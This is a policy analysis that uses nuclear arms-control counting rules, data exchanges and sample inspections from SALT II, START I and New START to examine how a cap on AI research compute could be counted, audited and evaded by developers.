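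### One force under two rules

Suppose the United States has 100 submarine missiles that can each carry eight warheads but have four, and 20 bombers that can each carry 20 weapons. START I counts the bombers as ten warheads each because they are American and carry long-range cruise missiles.

| | 100 missiles | 20 bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| New START | 400 | 20 | 420 |
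| Real load, with every bomber full | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Most the force could carry | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

START I's count is 200 above the real load, and New START's is 380 below it. START I overcounts the missiles by 400 and undercounts the bombers by 200, so its errors partly cancel. If the bombers carried only short-range weapons, START I would count each bomber as one, as New START does, and its total would be 820.

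If the owner now puts eight warheads on every missile, the START I total stays at 1,000, so the owner has no reason to hold back. Under New START the total rises to 820, and the owner has to make room for the extra 400 elsewhere. If the owner instead buys ten more bombers, which can carry 200 more weapons, START I adds 100 to the total and New START adds ten. Each rule is strict about one part of the force and lenient about another, which encourages the owner to expand where the rule is lenient.

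They also differ in what the other side must verify. Under START I, inspectors only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads attributed to it, so a missile with four warheads and one with eight both passed. New START required the actual number on each missile, so it allowed more warhead inspections.

### Charging a cluster by capacity, factor or meter

A ceiling on chip-hours for training and research raises the same choice. A cluster of 100,000 chips running 24 hours a day could use 72 million chip-hours in 30 days.

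The simplest rule counts all 72 million, as if the cluster did nothing but research. START I treated the Trident II the same way. An inspector needs to know only how many chips are there and for how long. The count can't be too low if the inventory is complete, but it is too high for any cluster that also serves customers or sits idle.

The parties could instead agree on a factor. If they decided that a typical cluster spends 60 percent of its time on training and research, this one would count as 43.2 million chip-hours. This would require the same access, apart from whatever evidence the parties want when they set the factor. The count would be too high for a developer that spends less than 60 percent of its cluster's time on training and research, and too low for one that spends more.

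Or they could meter the cluster. If 40 percent of the logged hours went to training and research, the cluster counts as 28.8 million. That figure is right if the logs are complete and the hours are labeled honestly, and checking both takes far more access than counting chips.

Capacity and factor rules share a weakness with START I in that doing more of the restricted activity doesn't increase the charge. A developer charged 43.2 million chip-hours could raise its research share from 40 to 90 percent, using 64.8 million for research, without increasing its charge. If many developers did this, a factor that was right on average at the start would soon be too low. The meter removes that incentive but gives developers a reason to label research as work for customers.

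The choice of rule can also change which developer appears to be the larger user. The second developer in this table has half as many chips but does little besides research.

| Million chip-hours in 30 days | Full capacity | Agreed 60% | Metered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 40% on research | 72 | 43.2 | 28.8 |
| 50,000 chips, 90% on research | 36 | 21.6 | 32.4 |

The first developer counts as using twice as much as the second by capacity or by factor, but less by meter. A company that sells a lot of AI services would want the meter, much as the United States, with its half-full Trident missiles, wanted New START's count of actual warheads. A company with few customers would prefer an agreed number. In a negotiation between two countries, the one that used more of its chips to serve customers would gain more from metering, so it would have more reason to let foreign inspectors read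 its companies' logs.

A meter also has to separate research from other work, a distinction that Dean and Larsen could not define crisply. New START avoided a similar problem by counting conventional warheads along with nuclear ones, and a meter could likewise count everything except service to outside customers as research. If the cluster spent another 15 percent of its time on safety work and internal tools, the charge would rise from 28.8 million to 39.6 million. The developer would use part of its allowance on work that the ceiling wasn't meant to restrict, but nobody would have to judge the purpose of each job.

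Two START I rules could also help limit the damage from a wrong number. The treaty's bomber discount stopped after a fixed number of aircraft. The 60 percent factor could likewise apply only to a developer's first 100,000 chips, with the rest charged at full capacity, so a developer that expanded and used its new chips for research would get no discount on them. The 40 percent rule for new missiles set a minimum charge, however few warheads the owner had tested. A metered charge could have a minimum too. If it were 30 percent of capacity, a developer with 100,000 chips that claimed to spend only 10 percent on research would be charged 21.6 million chip-hours instead of 7.2 million. That would limit what it could gain from false labels, but it would overcharge a company that really did sell nearly all its time.

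### Whether a type rule could replace the meter

Under a rule modelled on SALT II, a cluster that has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, would count as a training cluster from then on. A regulator might hope to avoid metering by using this rule, which seems easy to apply because it depends on a single past event.

But training a model gives outsiders no signal comparable to a missile's flight test. They can see when a developer releases a model, and perhaps that a large site is drawing a lot of power, but the developer's own records are the best evidence of where it did the training. The regulator would need some of those records, or staff willing to talk, to apply the rule.

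The type rule would also miss most experiments. Suppose a developer has five clusters of 100,000 chips each and trained its latest model on one of them. The rule would charge 72 million chip-hours a month for that cluster and nothing for the other four. If the developer now uses the first cluster only for customers and spends 40 percent of the other four on experiments, its real research use is 115.2 million chip-hours a month. The charge would be 43.2 million too low, and every hour it counted would have gone to customers. If the developer later trained a model on each of the other clusters, the rule would charge for all five, or 360 million chip-hours a month, which is the developer's full capacity.

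SALT II's rule was also stricter than this one. It counted every launcher of a type that a party had tested with MIRVs, including launchers that had never held such a missile. An equivalent rule for compute would count every cluster of the same design as one that had trained a frontier model. It would cover all four clusters in the example if they had the same chips and network, and the regulator would need evidence about only one of them. It would also cover many cloud companies' clusters that did no research, unless the companies could show a difference, as the Soviet Union was supposed to do for its tankers.

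It is not obvious what that difference could be. Training a large model on many chips at once needs fast connections between them, so a site with slow connections would be a poor place for it. But a developer could still run small experiments there on a few machines and produce training data with ordinary inference. Slow connections would therefore support a sublimit on large training runs better than a ceiling on all research. The owner could also replace the network later, so inspectors would have to go back to check.

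A metered system could still start from a type rule, counting every large cluster of a design suitable for training at full capacity unless its owner opened the logs and showed a lower figure. START I similarly assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile type and gave credit for warheads removed, though the evidence was a new platform on the missile rather than logs. The owner of the 100,000 chips could keep its logs private and be charged 72 million, or open them and be charged 28.8 million.

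How an attribution rule would work depends on the number that applies when an owner refuses access. Russia kept inspectors out of its bomber bunkers, but this did not raise its total under the ceiling because each bomber counted as one warhead. If a closed cluster counted at the agreed 60 percent, a developer that spent 90 percent of its time on research would keep its logs closed and be charged 21.6 million fewer chip-hours a month. If the cluster counted at full capacity, the developer would gain nothing by refusing. The drawback is that a government with secret military clusters, or a cloud company that had promised its customers privacy, would also be charged for full capacity, and both would press for a lower number.

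## Checking a declared total: data exchange and sample inspections

In February 2018 Russia declared 1,444 warheads under New START and the United States declared 1,350, according to the Arms Control Association. Most of these warheads were under the nose cones of missiles in silos and submarines, where satellites couldn't see them, so each government had to decide whether to believe the other's total. New START helped by requiring each party to break its total down into figures for particular bases and missiles, any of which the other party might check.

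### From a total to a single missile

Twice a year, each party reported figures for its forces by base and by type of weapon. The figures went into a shared database that gave the number of warheads on all the missiles at each base, according to the Congressional Research Service. The treaty's Protocol, as published by the U.S. Department of Defense, has separate parts for the categories of data, the notifications and the inspections.

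A party could understate its total of warheads on missiles only by understating the figure for at least one base. When inspectors came to that base, the party then had to give too low a warhead count for at least one missile there, and the inspectors might open that missile.

Notifications kept the database current between exchanges. A party reported when it moved a missile or launcher from one declared facility to another, and gave at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. The United States also told Russia whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

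Each ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, which its owner listed in the database under the facility that held it. START I had recorded identifiers only for mobile ICBMs. Identifying every missile and bomber let inspectors find a discrepancy without counting warheads. A missile was in the wrong place if the database listed its identifier at another base, and undeclared if the database didn't contain the identifier.

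Each party could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Up to ten, called Type One, were at bases with deployed weapons. The other eight, called Type Two, were at places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges, which held only non-deployed or converted items. Type Two inspectors could also visit a site that a party had removed from the list, to check that it had not returned to its old use.

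START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. Under New START, inspectors could check a base's data and open a missile on a single Type One visit, which had taken two visits under START I. Counted that way, New START's ten Type One and eight Type Two visits a year were equivalent to START I's 28.

Both governments used their full allowance of inspections under New START. Each made 18 in 2011, and the two had exchanged over 2,300 notifications when the State Department published its *New START Treaty Implementation Update* in 2012. By February 2018 the Arms Control Association counted 252 inspections, which matches the treaty's combined limit of 36 a year for seven years, and more than 14,700 notifications, an average of nearly six a day.

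### One inspection of a deployed missile

Suppose an ICBM base has 50 deployed missiles, and the database lists 80 warheads there. The other party sends a team at short notice, on a type of aircraft that the host has already accepted. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, each party had to list its inspection aircraft within five days of the treaty's entry into force, and the other had ten days to object.

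Before the inspection begins, the hosts tell the inspectors how many warheads are on each missile at the base. They might say that 35 missiles have one warhead and 15 have three, for a total of 80. The inspectors then choose one missile to inspect.

The hosts expose the front of that missile so the inspectors can count the reentry vehicles. The hosts may cover the vehicles to hide anything that doesn't bear on the number, but each one must remain distinguishable. The inspectors compare their count with the number in the briefing. If the hosts said three, the declaration is false whether there are two or four.

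The order of these steps makes the inspection useful. Suppose the 35 missiles really have two warheads each, so the base has 115. To hide the extra warheads, the hosts have to claim only one for each of the 35 before they know which missile the team will choose. If the team chose first, the hosts could tell the truth about that missile and lie about all the others.

Each bomber counted as one warhead toward the ceiling, whatever it could carry, so bombers needed no such briefing. Inspectors could still count any nuclear weapons aboard, and the two sides showed each other aircraft in exhibitions. In the treaty's first year, the US Air Force displayed a B-2A and demonstrated to the Russians that its B-1B bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons.

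### The Moscow Treaty's unchecked total

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set a ceiling but had no agreed counting rule, data exchange or inspections of its own. While START I lasted, its inspectors still visited missile bases, but they were checking START I's numbers. They could confirm that a Trident II had no more than eight warheads, but couldn't establish that it had four.

When the United States announced 2,126 deployed warheads for May 2009, Russia therefore had no right to verify the figure. It could not tell from START I's attributed total, which was more than twice as high, whether the real number was 2,126 or 3,000. After START I expired in December 2009, neither side could inspect the other's missiles for 16 months, until New START's inspections began in April 2011.

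The deadline for meeting the ceiling was 31 December 2012, the same day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced the treaty before then, so neither government ever had to show that it had complied.

Neither side needed to cheat, because both were reducing their forces anyway. The United States, by its own counting rules, was below 2,200 warheads before the end of 2009. The Moscow Treaty is evidence that two governments can announce a common total without verification when each already plans to meet it. It did not test whether an unverified total would restrain a government that wanted to exceed it.

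### What ten checks a year can find

Ten Type One inspections a year let a party open at most ten of the other side's missiles. Suppose the other side has 400 deployed missiles and wants to hide 40 extra warheads (2.6 percent of New START's ceiling of 1,550). It could put one extra warhead on each of 40 missiles, or four on each of ten.

If 40 of the 400 missiles carry more warheads than declared, a missile picked at random has a 90 percent chance of matching its declaration. The chance that ten such picks all match is 0.9^10, or 35 percent, so the inspectors catch the violation about 65 percent of the time. If only ten missiles carry extra warheads, each pick has a 97.5 percent chance of matching, and the inspectors catch the violation about 22 percent of the time. The table shows the chances of detection over longer periods, assuming that the owner leaves the extra warheads in place and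 inspectors make a new random selection each time.

| How the owner hides 40 warheads | One year | Three years | Seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra on each of 40 missiles | 65% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Four extra on each of 10 missiles | 22% | 53% | 83% |

An owner who wants to cheat would therefore do best to put the extra warheads on a few missiles, if those missiles have room. By the estimates in the previous section, the American Trident II carried about four warheads and could carry eight, so filling ten of them would add about 40. Most Russian missiles already carried full loads. Russia therefore learned more from opening missiles than the United States did, because the United States could work out most of the Russian total from the number and type of the missiles.

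A larger violation is harder to hide. If the owner put four extra warheads on each of 100 missiles, it would gain 400 warheads, about a quarter of the ceiling, and inspectors would have a 94 percent chance of finding at least one of these missiles within a year. A small violation would gain a government little, and it would have to weigh that gain against the risk of being caught with a missile carrying more warheads than it told inspectors.

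One year of clean inspections rules out only large violations. If more than about a quarter of the missiles carried more warheads than declared, inspectors would have less than a 5 percent chance of getting ten clean checks in a row that year. Seven clean years, or 70 checks, lower that threshold to about 4 percent, or 17 missiles out of 400, provided that the owner kept the same missiles overloaded throughout.

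The calculation also assumes that inspectors can reach every missile. They can't reach a submarine on patrol, so a country could keep extra warheads at sea and remove them before the submarine returned to port. That would take careful planning by many people, any of whom might reveal it.

### True descriptions and complete lists

These figures measure how well inspectors can check the missiles on the list. If a party hid 40 missiles at an undeclared site, inspectors choosing from the list would have no chance of picking one, however many visits they made. Checking that a party has declared all its items is therefore a separate task from checking that it has described the declared ones truthfully.

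The parties relied mainly on national technical means to check that declarations were complete. Satellites can search a whole country for new silos or missile garrisons without relying on the locations it has declared. New START made the search easier by restricting where mobile ICBMs could be. Deployed ones had to be based at ICBM bases, and non-deployed ones were limited to certain kinds of facility, such as storage and repair sites. A mobile missile found elsewhere, with no notification to explain it, would be a violation even if nobody knew the total.

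Unique identifiers helped inspectors detect a hidden missile if its owner brought it into a base to join the declared force. The missile would have either a number that wasn't in the database or another missile's number, and inspectors could discover the duplicate if they saw both.

START I had gone further by putting inspectors at the factory. A fence surrounded the plant that assembled mobile ICBMs, and every vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage had to leave through one gate with scales and other measuring devices. American inspectors at the Russian plant in Votkinsk could count the missiles as they came out, although one inspector said months could go by without a missile to inspect.

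New START dropped START I's continuous monitoring at the gate of Russia's mobile missile factory, which had given Washington a count of new mobile missiles that didn't depend on Moscow's declarations. Critics objected to the change. The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* listed twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition under START I and argued that only two of the old treaty's verification provisions had survived relatively intact, one of them the reliance on national technical means. The calculation that New START's 18 annual inspections are equivalent to START I's 28 doesn't address the loss of the independent count, because it concerns missiles already declared.

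The Congressional Research Service explains why the United States agreed to end monitoring at the gate. After 15 years of START I, the United States was confident that it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had. The Soviet Union had built dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, but Russia was adding fewer than ten. To hide 40, Russia would have had to set aside every missile it built for more than four years, while it was struggling to replace the ones it was retiring. The case for ending the monitoring thus depended on low Russian production and on the records that the monitoring had produced.

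Satellites couldn't replace inspections. In January 2023, after Russia had stopped admitting inspectors, the State Department reported that it could not certify Russian compliance, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Sampling a developer's compute

As Lifland points out in his argument for compute accounts, auditors of a compute cap would face the same two jobs. Sampling can help only with the chips they can see.

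Some companies already declare part of their compute use to investors. Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent of the total. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost up to $640 million more and that at least 66 percent of the total went to training, research and internal use. Counting free access as serving customers would raise the serving share to as much as 34 percent.

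Securities law punishes false statements in such a filing, which gives investors some reason to trust the total. But the filing doesn't list how many chips of each type Anthropic uses, and it treats compute as a single resource shared by all the company's work. Like a national warhead total with no figures for individual bases, it doesn't let an auditor pick one cluster or project and check the claim.

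Dean and Larsen would supply the missing detail with a log of every job. An inspector can open a missile a week after the declaration and count the warheads, but chip time leaves only records, so an auditor who arrives a week later is checking the company's account of what happened. The logs therefore have to be hard to change afterwards, which matters less when the inspector can see the object itself.

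The missile calculation also applies to the scheme's sample of about 30 non-capabilities projects, weighted by compute. Suppose 5 percent of the compute in this category went to capabilities research, and reviewers recognise every false entry they see. Each draw then has a 95 percent chance of missing the false work. All 30 draws miss it with probability 0.95^30, or about 21 percent, so the sample has about a 79 percent chance of catching it.

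Sampling in proportion to compute also means a company gains nothing by putting all its disguised research into one big project. A missile with four hidden warheads is no more likely to be picked for inspection than a missile with one, so concentrating hidden warheads on fewer missiles makes them harder to catch. But a project that uses four times as many chip-hours is four times as likely to be picked, even if its label is false, as long as the log gives the hours correctly.

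The weak point is that reviewers may not recognise a false entry when they draw one. An inspector can count the reentry vehicles on a missile, but a reviewer has to judge what a project was for from a description the company wrote. The table shows how the chance of detection falls if reviewers recognise only some of the false entries they draw.

| Share of drawn false entries that reviewers recognise | Chance of catching the violation in one report |
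|---|---|
| All | 79% |
| Half | 53% |
| One in five | 26% |
| One in ten | 14% |

Frequent reports could make up for poor reviewers. If the company reported every two weeks, reviewers would see 780 projects a year, and even if they recognised only one false entry in ten, they would have a 98 percent chance of catching at least one. This assumes their misses are independent of one another. If the company has learned to describe capabilities research so that it always passes for safety work, reviewing 780 projects is no better than reviewing 30.

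Published descriptions are closer to the briefing at the missile base than to the count. An auditor could get nearer to a count by taking the code and data recorded for a sampled job, rerunning part of it on other chips, and checking whether the results match. A match would show that the job was the one in the log, but the auditor would still have to judge the job's purpose. As at the missile base, the company should have to finalise its declaration, in this case the log, before it learns which projects the auditor has drawn.

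If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach means percentage points of all compute, a company subject to a 15 percent cap could exceed it by 40 percent within that error. The same excess over New START's warhead ceiling would be 620 warheads, compared with 40 in the sampling example. However, their estimate includes ways of cheating that inspecting a sample of projects wouldn't detect.

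The sample of 30 would probably catch a 6-point error if all of it were in the category the sample covers. In the example of a company that has slowed down, non-capabilities R&D is 11 percent of compute. If 6 of those 11 points were disguised capabilities work, more than half of the draws would be false entries, and reviewers who recognised one false entry in ten would still have about an 80 percent chance of noticing at least one in a single report.

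A company would do better to hide its research under serving customers or idle compute, which the proposed sample doesn't cover. Serving customers takes up 51 percent of compute in the same example, so if a tenth of that were really research, the company would be hiding about 5 percent of its compute. Another 7 percent is idle, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work, and the company could run research on chips it reported as idle.

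An auditor could also sample customer accounts, weighted by chip-hours, and contact the customers selected. Where a contract bars the company from keeping transcripts, the auditor could confirm that the customer existed and had paid, but could not see what the model did for that customer.

Revenue is a rougher check. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and research disguised as serving customers would lower that figure. But the figure was about $1.10 a year earlier. Since it can rise sixfold in a year for ordinary commercial reasons, a drop of a tenth would be weak evidence of disguised research.

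### What an inspection gives away

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. But Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on the defence website War on the Rocks, that more verification is not always better for an agreement, because each gain in assurance may also expose something valuable.

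In the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would accept, not technical calculations. Suppose a year brought 20 doubtful tremors and one of them was a test. Three inspections would have found it 15 percent of the time and seven 35 percent, so neither proposal came close to guaranteeing detection. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

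Daley applies this to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Developers and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request site access if something looked wrong. He thinks the problems make each other worse. For example, better AI tools would help the secretariat find violations in the records, but would also let it infer more about how a laboratory trains its models. The laboratory would then want to hand over less, and domestic opponents could point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspections.

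His agreement only gives warning of large runs, which he calls a weaker bargain than a capability cap. Under a cap on research compute, inspectors would also have to check what the smaller jobs were for, which his agreement doesn't require. He adds that verification can't create a common interest in restraint. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being ahead would have little reason to accept even a warning system.

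Stronger verification doesn't always require revealing more secrets. Under New START, inspectors learned how many warheads a missile had, while covers on the reentry vehicles, if they worked, hid the warheads' design. This was possible because the inspectors needed only a number. Checking a cap on total chip-hours also requires only a number, so a company could reveal how long each job ran and hide the code. Checking a cap on capabilities R&D requires knowing what each job was for, and the code and data that would show this are the company's most valuable secrets.

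One way to avoid this problem is the previous section's rule, which counts all compute as research unless it serves outside customers. Inspectors can check this without seeing the research itself, so the secrets at risk are mostly the customers'.

A developer could also make its records hard to alter while keeping them private. Each day it would deposit with the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the log but reveals nothing about its contents. When the auditor later draws 30 jobs, the developer opens only those entries, and the auditor confirms that they match the fingerprint. As at the missile base, the declaration is fixed before the inspector chooses what to check. This method does not detect entries that were false when the developer wrote them.

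Daley's joint secretariat would keep raw records away from the rival government, but its staff would still be nationals of particular countries, and one leak could expose several companies at once. An auditor inside one country can protect records more easily, because it can sign confidentiality agreements that the country's courts will enforce. Such safeguards therefore suit a domestic cap better than a treaty with China.

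Alternatively, an AI system could read the code on the developer's premises and tell inspectors only whether each job counts as capabilities research. But both sides would have to trust the system, and a developer with its own copy could reword a project until it passed.

Other proposed checks do not rely on the company's records. Security features inside a chip could attest to the work it had done, and separate devices attached to the chips could monitor them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could reveal violations that the hardware missed. Six independent checks, each with a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, would together catch it 88 percent of the time. But the chips and the monitoring devices would be in buildings that the developer controls, so a developer that could defeat one might well defeat the others. China would also have to trust security features that American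 firms had designed.

In 2023 Mauricio Baker concluded from a study of nuclear verification that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to levels that arms control had managed. That preparation, which includes developing ways to check hardware without exposing private information, is still unfinished. David (in Somerville) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He describes himself as a non-expert and used AI agents heavily for his research.

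The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more optimistic and lists the amount of compute and its division between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. The two views are compatible if the checks available now are the ones that need the most trust. A human auditor with full access to a company's logs could start work today, but the tools that would let a rival government check the same logs without reading them are still missing.

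David thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the new tools would let the data centres reopen later. Inspectors could easily check a closed data centre by seeing whether it was drawing power, without learning anything about the models inside.

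## What the total leaves out: reserves, converted launchers and hidden compute

A ceiling covers only what the parties have agreed to count. Similar items fall just outside it, such as a bomber with slightly too little range or a warhead in storage. Each government wanted the other's doubtful items counted and its own left out, and they usually argued about how quickly an uncounted item could return to use.

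### The Backfire bomber

The Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, was a Soviet bomber designed to attack Europe and American aircraft carriers. If it could also reach the United States, it arguably counted as a heavy bomber and belonged under SALT II's ceiling.

American agencies disagreed about the Backfire's range. In December 1976 the CIA and the State Department estimated it at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles and the Air Force at 5,400, according to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. Analysts had to work out from photographs how much fuel the aircraft could hold, and their results depended heavily on their assumptions. The true range was near the bottom of the CIA's estimate.

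The Soviet Union could also have increased the Backfire's range. Early Backfires had probes for refuelling in flight, and with a tanker they could have reached many American targets. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980), a study by a US Air Force colonel, reports that the Defense Department thought extra fuel tanks could be added fairly quickly. However, the Soviet Union had few tankers, and American officials were confident that satellites would show Backfires operating with them.

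Counting the Backfire would have required Moscow to remove about 385 delivery vehicles instead of 254. It had built 131 Backfires by July 1979, according to the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), in addition to the 2,504 delivery vehicles it declared. Washington also had something to lose, because American officials expected Moscow to insist in return on counting US aircraft in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union.

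In January 1976 Kissinger offered to exclude the 120 Backfires already built from the total and count all later ones. When the Soviets refused, he proposed a separate limit of 275 until 1982, as part of a trade involving American cruise missiles, but that failed too. Brezhnev had told two American presidents that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and he treated it as a matter of personal honour.

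SALT II left the Backfire out. At the Vienna summit in June 1979, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement promising not to increase the aircraft's production rate or give it intercontinental range, but the statement didn't specify the rate. Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 a year, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to answer. Croker writes that Brezhnev confirmed the figure the next day. Carter then declared the Soviet commitments essential to American obligations under the treaty, according to the record published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

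The promise about range remained in dispute. In August the White House told the Senate that any significant improvement in the Backfire's range or payload would be inconsistent with the Soviet assurances. The Soviet government replied that it wasn't bound by American interpretations of its statement.

START I left the Backfire out again. The Soviet Union promised separately to have no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy, and not to equip them for refuelling in flight. According to the official American commentary on these two limits, "There is no freedom to mix between them" (Federation of American Scientists, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*). The promise was politically binding, so a government could abandon it without legal penalty. Soviet factories built just under 500 Backfires in all, so the limits probably never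 forced a cut.

The same commentary describes a looser promise on nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. Each side agreed to deploy no more than 880, which was more than the United States had or planned to have. Neither promised anything about the number in storage.

### Stored warheads and the limit of 800

New START's warhead limit also excluded warheads in storage. The treaty neither counted nor tracked a warhead once crews had taken it off a missile, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2011 Kristensen estimated that the United States had 2,290 strategic warheads in reserve, more than the 1,800 it declared under the treaty. Russia had few strategic warheads in reserve besides its bomber weapons because its missiles already carried full loads.

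The United States also had room on its missiles for its spare warheads. Its 288 deployed submarine missiles carried about 1,152 warheads and could have carried twice as many. Its 450 ICBMs carried about 500. If all the ICBMs could again take three each, the two forces could have gone from about 1,650 warheads to more than 3,600 without new missiles. Only the United States could have risen far above the two countries' shared ceiling of 1,550 in this way.

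Loading the reserve would have taken time, because crews have to open missiles one by one and submarines have to come into port. Crews could have loaded bombers fastest, probably within days, because some of their weapons were in bunkers at the same bases. While New START's inspections continued, inspectors could also have discovered a large upload at any base they visited.

New START guarded against a quick build-up mainly by limiting launchers. The US State Department said the ceiling of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers was meant to limit each side's ability to "break out". A stored missile cannot be used without a launcher, so the treaty did not limit stored missiles, although it tracked them and banned systems designed for reloading a launcher rapidly.

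START I counted empty launchers as deployed, so some submarine missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while identical ones beside them didn't. New START ended this by counting only missiles in launchers, and it required each side to notify the other when it loaded or removed one.

In the first New START data, the United States had 1,124 launchers and bombers, 242 of them non-deployed. Russia had 865, of which 344 were non-deployed. To meet the limit of 800, the United States had to remove 324 and Russia 65. The treaty didn't limit reserves directly, so a country with a small deployed force could have a large reserve. In September 2022 the United States had 141 non-deployed launchers and bombers, and Russia had 219. Both figures include test launchers, so neither country could have put its whole reserve into service.

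### Conversions that Russia could not confirm

The American total first came down to 800 in 2017. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, attributes the latest reductions to removing the nuclear role of some bombers and reducing the number of launch tubes on submarines. The treaty allowed a party to stop counting bombers and launch tubes that it had converted so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons or launch ballistic missiles.

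In February 2018, Russia's Foreign Ministry said it could not confirm the conversion of 56 Trident II launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, the Russian state news agency TASS reported. The ministry repeated both numbers in May 2021, according to TASS's *Russia publishes data on number of strategic offensive arms* (2021). It also objected that the United States had renamed four training silos and stopped declaring them. Counting the launchers, bombers and silos, it claimed, the United States was 101 over the limit.

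The 56 launchers were four tubes on each of 14 submarines. The Navy reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of the tube and bolted the covers shut. Crews could reverse this, but not easily. The US government maintained that the treaty didn't require conversions to be permanent, and that Russian inspectors could return to check the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

New START's Protocol supports part of each side's case. It let the owner choose among several ways to convert a tube, including making it too small for a missile or removing parts needed for a launch. But it also required that the other side be able to confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, the owner had to give a demonstration, and the Protocol didn't specify what would happen if the other side remained unconvinced.

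Bombers are an even harder case, because a B-52H can still fly and drop bombs after its conversion to a conventional role. The conversion changes only the equipment for nuclear weapons. The training silos were the weakest part of the complaint. The United States described them as replicas that couldn't launch a missile, although it had declared them under START I.

The 56 tubes had little military importance. With eight warheads on each missile, they would have added 448 warheads, far fewer than the United States could have put on missiles already in service. But the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2021, so returning even one tube to the total would have put it over the limit. Russia declared 767.

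Some Americans have since treated the conversions as reversible. A congressional commission called for planning to reopen the closed tubes and return some B-52Hs to a nuclear role, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

SALT II instead provided for a joint commission to agree on procedures for removing weapons from the totals, and required the parties to report removals at least twice a year (Article XVII, NTI copy). Agreeing on procedures beforehand would have avoided a quarrel like the one over the Trident tubes, but it would also have let either side hold up the other's conversions. SALT II never entered into force, so it is unclear which problem would have been worse.

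### Idle, switchable and undeclared chips

A cap on research compute would leave out three kinds of chip capacity that could matter later. Two appear in the owner's records, and Dean and Larsen's earlier example of a slowed-down company shows how large they could be. If the company has 100,000 chips, 20,000 are used for capabilities work, 51,000 serve customers and 7,000 are idle.

Some idle capacity, such as spare machines, is unavoidable. But using the 7,000 idle chips would raise capabilities compute by 35 percent, and spares could start within hours. A regulator could treat idle chips like launchers without missiles, by keeping them in the inventory and requiring notice when they start work.

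The chips serving customers are the larger reserve. If the company moved all of them to capabilities research, the number of chips doing that research would rise from 20,000 to 71,000, about three and a half times as many. Before the slowdown it used 66,000 chips for capabilities and 19,000 for customers, so the same switch would have increased its capabilities compute by less than a third. A cap that moves chips to customers without reducing the total number therefore makes the potential increase larger, just as the American reserve grew when crews took warheads off missiles.

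Commercial pressure discourages companies from moving chips from customers to research, a restraint that stored warheads lack. A company that does this loses revenue and may break contracts, and its customers would notice. This would probably prevent small or frequent switches, but it would do less to stop a company, or a government behind it, that expected a few months of extra research to be worth more than the lost business.

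A cap could also exempt chips that their owner had made unsuitable for research. This would raise the Trident question again, so the parties would need to settle in advance what the other side must be able to see, whether the change has to be permanent, and how the chips count while the two sides disagree.

Undeclared sites are a different problem, because sampling the declared jobs can't find them. Under the 10 percent cap that Lifland gives as an example, a company with 100,000 declared chips could use 10,000 for research. Another 10,000 at an undeclared site would double its research compute. Those chips would produce research every day, whereas a hidden missile contributes little until its owner uses it.

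Estimates of worldwide chip production are too rough to rule out a site of that size. A 1 percent error in Epoch AI's figure of 15 million H100-equivalents would be 150,000, enough for 15 such sites. A regulator would need manufacturers' records of individual chips, as New START needed an identifier for each missile, and would have to link those records to buildings and owners.

### A stock can be counted again

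Inspectors who miss a base in March can go in June and will probably find the same warheads there, but nobody can count in June the research chip-hours used in March, because compute is a flow and warheads are a stock.

The pledge on Backfire production also limited a flow, and the United States could check it by satellite. Photo-interpreters counted the aircraft once a year, using only pictures from mid-June to mid-July, when the images were clearest, and subtracted the previous year's total.

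| Mid-July | Backfires built so far | Built in the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 131 | 22 |
| 1980 | 161 | 30 |
| 1981 | 192 | 31 |
| 1982 | 223 | 31 |
| 1983 | 253 | 30 |

The average after the pledge was 30.5 aircraft a year, which put the Soviet Union two aircraft over in four years. A counting error or a disagreement about dates could explain that excess. The method worked because bombers could still be counted months after they left the factory. Research compute leaves behind models and ideas, and nobody can work back from those to the number of chip-hours that produced them.

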